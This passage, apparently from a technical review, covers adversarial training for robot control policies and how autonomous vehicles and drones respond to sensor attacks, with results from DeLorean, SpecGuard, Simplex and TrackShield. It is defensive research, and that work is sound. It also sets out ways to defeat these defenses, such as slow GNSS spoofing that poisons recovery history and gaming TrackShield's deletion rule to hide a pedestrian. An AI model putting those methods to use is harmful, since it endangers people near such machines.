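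By this test, early adversarial training lost performance mostly because of poor optimization. In Zhang and colleagues' 2020 experiments, it lowered PPO's clean return on Hopper from 3,168 to 174 when half the training steps were under attack, and to 6 when all of them were. SA-PPO scored far higher than these adversarially trained policies, both with and without an attack. On a simulated humanoid, SA-PPO raised clean return from 5,271 to 6,624, so ordinary training had also failed to find a better policy.

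SA-PPO lost 3,485 points of clean return on HalfCheetah. WocaR's clean return was 2,400 points higher than SA-PPO's, and its attacked return was also higher, even when the attacks included PA-AD, so at least 69% of SA-PPO's loss was avoidable.

Excessive pessimism during training causes some of these losses. WocaR can't calculate exactly which actions an attacker could cause, so it uses a larger set that may include actions the attacker couldn't cause. When Nakanishi and colleagues combined WocaR with a different learning algorithm, its worst-case values fell too low as the attack grew stronger, and performance collapsed on all four tasks. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related problem, in which overly strong training attacks make the task impossible and leave the policy with nothing useful to learn from. Liu and colleagues' safe training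 method reduces this risk by starting with small disturbances and gradually increasing them.

Nakanishi and colleagues found a trade-off between clean and attacked performance on HalfCheetah with several methods, which suggests that some of the remaining loss is inherent. But PPO's clean return is an unreliable baseline for measuring that loss. Without an attack, the method that chooses among five policies earned 41% more than PPO on Walker2d, so a robust policy that matches PPO may still be well below what the robot could achieve.

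## What should the controller do once an attack is detected?

After an alarm, the controller should usually discard only the attacked sensor and use the others to keep going or to reach a place where the machine can stop safely. In one simulated test without obstacles, vehicles that did this completed every mission with up to three of their five sensor types under attack. Stopping at once can be more dangerous than continuing, and an attacker may set off the alarm just to make the machine stop.

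### Why an alarm is not enough

An alarm doesn't slow the machine down or replace the reading it has lost. A car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) covers 10 meters during a detection delay of half a second. Hard braking at 7 meters per second squared then takes another

20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 29 meters

so the car stops about 39 meters after the attack began. Suppose the last trustworthy camera image showed 60 meters of clear road. The car can drive for only about one more second before it has to brake, or it won't stop within the road it has seen. The whole sequence takes 4.4 seconds, and a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers 6.6 meters in that time, enough to step off the sidewalk into the car's lane.

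*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) notes that most research on safety monitors focuses on detecting wrong predictions, although a monitor also has to trigger a suitable response. The main responses differ in what they need and how long they last.

| Response | What it needs | How long it stays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the suspect sensor | Correct diagnosis and enough other sensors | As long as the other sensors are sufficient |
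| Estimate the reading from a motion model | A correct starting state | Usually seconds, because errors grow |
| Hand over to a simpler controller | Trustworthy readings and an early enough handover | As long as its readings and assumptions hold |
| Slow down | Traffic that can adapt | Longer than at full speed, but not indefinitely |
| Stop | A safe place to stop | Indefinitely for many arms, until the battery runs low for a hovering drone |
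| Call a human | Someone ready to act, with reliable information | Only once that person has taken control |

### Ignoring only the attacked sensor

*Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* presents DeLorean, a system that infers which sensors an attacker has compromised from errors in position, speed, rotation and other quantities over several steps. DeLorean then replaces those sensors' data with estimates based on stored readings from before the attack, and keeps using the other sensors.

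The researchers compared it with PID-Piper, which relies on a learned model of the vehicle, and with a method that ignores every sensor after an alarm. The table shows the share of simulated missions completed with each method.

| Sensor types attacked | PID-Piper | Ignore all sensors | DeLorean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 82% | 88% |
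| 5 | 0% | 82% | 82% |

Ignoring sensors that aren't under attack can lengthen a mission and take the vehicle off course. When one sensor type was attacked, a method that ignored all sensors made missions 14.5% longer, compared with 2.4% for DeLorean, which ignores only the attacked sensors. In a separate trial, a drone using the first method climbed to 18 meters instead of 10 and later landed 15 meters from its target.

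DeLorean also responded to fewer false alarms. In 20 attack-free missions in a light wind, it started an unnecessary recovery in one, while three simpler diagnosis methods each did so in three or four. With so few missions, the difference could be due to chance.

A gradual attack on satellite positioning went unnoticed for 15 to 18 seconds. DeLorean therefore keeps enough history to go back to a time before such an attack started. An attacker who stayed hidden for longer could fill that history with false positions.

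### Estimating the missing reading

A motion model can replace a missing position measurement for a short time. *Portable Active Recovery under Timed and Position-Dependent Visual Outages* (Zhang and Jiao, 2026) simulated drones that lost their cameras and had to rely on inertial sensors. The estimated position was wrong by about 8 centimeters after 4 seconds and 25 to 30 centimeters after 7. If the error kept growing with the square of time, it would reach 4.5 meters after 30 seconds. A real drone would probably drift faster, because the simulated sensors started without any constant bias. A drone that stops using a compromised camera has the same problem with drift, although the simulated outages weren't attacks.

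Longer attacks and attacks on several sensors make estimation harder. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) found that both made methods based on Kalman filter predictions perform worse at controlling a simulated cart that balances a pole.

An outside position reference can stop the error caused by spoofing from growing. In simulations from *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026), forged satellite signals moved drones' reported positions up to 3.6 meters from their true ones over 400 seconds. When a few drones had trusted position references and the others measured their distances to drones in the swarm, the average error stayed at about half a meter, even for drones without a reference of their own.

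The controller also needs a safe destination. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) describes a drone that detects a forged altitude, predicts its real altitude from a physical model and returns to a safe height. According to the paper, earlier recovery methods need mission planners to choose safe destinations in advance, which makes the methods hard to adapt to new conditions.

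### Handing over to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. A monitor switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe. Suppose a delivery robot moves at 2 m/s and its simple controller can only brake, at 2 m/s², so the robot needs 1 meter to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel 0.2 meters between checks, so the monitor has to switch when an obstacle is still at least 1.2 meters away.

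This works well when the complex controller makes a mistake, but it doesn't protect against a false reading that both controllers use. If a forged signal shows the obstacle 5 meters away when it is 1 meter away, the monitor does nothing. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) tested a simulated drone with an ordinary safety filter, which corrects commands that would break a safety limit. The drone still broke the limit in two of four sensor attacks. In one of them, the attacker reduced the position reading to a fifth of its true value. If the limit were 2 meters, a drone could fly 10 meters out before the filter registered a violation.

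*SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) combines a backup controller with estimates that reduce the effect of false readings. The backup takes over after an alarm and is designed to stay within limits on altitude, speed and distance from obstacles. Unlike a Simplex backup, it is a neural network without a proof of safety.

In simulation, SpecGuard completed 92% of missions under abrupt attacks and 90% under gradual ones, with no collisions. When the researchers kept the estimates but returned control to the ordinary controller, only 46% of missions succeeded, because that controller overcorrected.

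In SpecGuard's tests, DeLorean completed only about 46% of missions under abrupt attacks, and 81% of its failures were collisions. These tests included obstacles and required a vehicle to finish within 5 meters of its destination. DeLorean's earlier, much better results came from tests without obstacles that allowed up to 10 meters.

The researchers also ran 20 missions under attack on a real drone, which completed 18, and 20 on a real ground rover, which completed them all. SpecGuard took 14% to 15% more processor time and made missions about 6% to 7% longer. But the researchers inserted the false readings through software, and most of their tests attacked one type of sensor at a time. When they attacked satellite positioning and gyroscopes together in simulation, the drone broke its limits in 24% of cases, compared with 13.5% for abrupt attacks on single sensors.

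### Slowing down, stopping or calling a human

Slowing down gives every other response more time. At 10 m/s, the car in the earlier example stops 12 meters after the attack begins, instead of 39. But the car still lacks a reliable sensor reading, and an attacker can keep it slow. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025) measures how a detector's accuracy affects how much of a route a robot travels at an unsafe speed. It also notes that delays can cause time-sensitive missions to fail.

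Stopping helps only if the attack ends while the machine waits. Zhang and Jiao tested this with two kinds of camera outage. One lasted eight seconds wherever the drone was, and the other lasted until the drone left a dark zone 1.35 meters long. The drone could not distinguish the two at first. The table shows successful flights out of 96, all with the same basic flight controller.

| Response | Eight-second outage | Dark zone |
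|---|---|---|
| Continue as planned | 70 | 69 |
| Hover and wait | 93 | 0 |
| Back up, then wait or continue | 92 | 70 |
| Back up and also use a stored map | 93 | 85 |

In the last two rows, the drone brakes and retraces its path for about half a meter. If the camera recovers, the controller treats the outage as a dark zone and later crosses it without vision. Otherwise the drone waits for up to six seconds and then continues. With the map, the full method delayed the drone by 9 to 13 seconds.

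A printed patch on a wall resembles the dark zone, because waiting in front of it changes nothing, while a brief laser attack is more like the timed outage, because it ends on its own. An attacker who keeps a laser on the drone as it moves could defeat both backing up and waiting. The simulated drones flew at only about 0.2 m/s, and a car on a busy road can't back up to test its camera.

A human driver needs time to take over. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, normally requires a car to wait at least ten seconds for the driver to respond before it begins an automatic stop, though it can begin sooner after a severe failure. At 20 m/s, the car travels 200 meters in ten seconds, so it needs another safe response in the meantime. A remote operator may be looking at the same falsified image as the car.

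### When the attacker wants the machine to stop

An attacker who can't control a machine's movements may still be able to set off its alarm. If the controller brakes whenever its sensors disagree, even an unconvincing false signal can make it brake. A harmless object may also set off the alarm, as an umbrella did with VOGUES about two thirds of the time.

A sudden stop can itself cause a crash. Suppose two cars are traveling at 20 m/s, 20 meters apart, and the rear driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the front car brakes at 7 m/s², it stops after 29 meters. The rear car travels 30 meters before braking and another 29 while braking at the same rate, so it needs 59 meters but has only 49. If the front car brakes at 3 m/s² instead, the rear car can stop in time, but the front car needs 67 meters of clear road ahead.

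The attacker may want the robot to stop. Dash and colleagues warn that a drone that lands after an alarm may come down in a dangerous place or in the attacker's hands. A delivery robot that stops whenever its camera seems compromised would be easy to trap and rob.

Ferreira and colleagues argue that stopping for every object a sensor detects is too conservative. An emergency braking system might stop for a pedestrian but slow only slightly for a moving vehicle. The same approach could limit the harm from false alarms. A single weak alarm would cause mild slowing, and stronger evidence from a second source would cause a stop. But waiting for that evidence delays detection further.

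High detection rates don't resolve this trade-off. *TRACER* (2026) reports that its recovery system for adaptive cruise control activated in all ten test episodes for each of six attacks. That rate covers only attacked episodes, so it doesn't measure how often the system would activate in ordinary traffic.

### Attacks that overload the object tracker

Some attacks create so many false detections that the tracker can't finish its work in time, and the controller then acts on old information. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackShield*, present a defense against one such attack, called SlowTrack. It monitors six quantities in each frame:

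- the number of tracks in memory
- the change in that number since the last frame
- the number of detections that match no existing track
- the number of tracks multiplied by the number of detections
- the share of tracks that match a detection
- the share of detections that match a track

TrackShield compares each quantity x with its recent average μ, using

z = (x − μ) / s

where s is the quantity's normal variation. It combines the scores, treating rises in the first four quantities and falls in the last two as suspicious. After one suspicious frame, it allows at most 15 new tracks per frame. If three of the last five frames are suspicious, it also deletes tracks that are new or poorly supported. A separate limit on how many tracks and detections the program may compare is always active.

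The researchers tested it on street video with an embedded computer. The last row comes from a separate accuracy test on the same video.

| Measure | Normal, no defense | Normal, TrackShield | Attack, no defense | Attack, TrackShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tracking time | 3.3 ms | 4.4 ms | 139.9 ms | 6.3 ms |
| Frames over the 50 ms deadline | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Real objects missed | 32% | 33% | 68% | 99.8% |

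TrackShield added about 1 millisecond per frame and met the deadline almost every time. But it did not restore tracking, and it missed even more real objects than the undefended tracker. Gu and colleagues argue that even poor output, if prompt, gives other safety systems a chance to respond. For this to work, TrackShield must warn the controller, because an almost empty list of objects would otherwise look like an empty road. A controller that braked at every intervention would brake too often, since TrackShield also intervened in 5.2% of normal frames in the accuracy test.

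Gu and colleagues computed their attack against the undefended system and then ran it against TrackShield, so they did not test an adaptive attacker. TrackShield's limit on comparisons holds for any attack, but an attacker can overload other parts of the system. With a different tracker that also recognizes objects by appearance, TrackShield reduced the time per frame only from 26.7 to 10.9 seconds, because the appearance step ran before the limit applied.

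An attacker could also exploit the deletion rule. In one test under attack, the rule was active in 341 of 400 frames and deleted every track that began in those frames. An attacker who keeps the rule active might therefore hide a pedestrian who has just come into view, without attacking the pedestrian's own image.

### What vehicle rules require

UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, requires manufacturers to have processes to monitor, detect and respond to cyberattacks. Their vehicles must include measures to detect and prevent attacks and must support later analysis of them. The regulation doesn't specify whether a car should brake, ignore a sensor or ask the driver to take over after an alarm.

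The regulation's list of threats includes forged satellite navigation messages and interference with sensors, but not adversarial patches. Manufacturers must also assess any other relevant risk, which could include patches, but the regulation doesn't require a car to pass any test with a patch in view.
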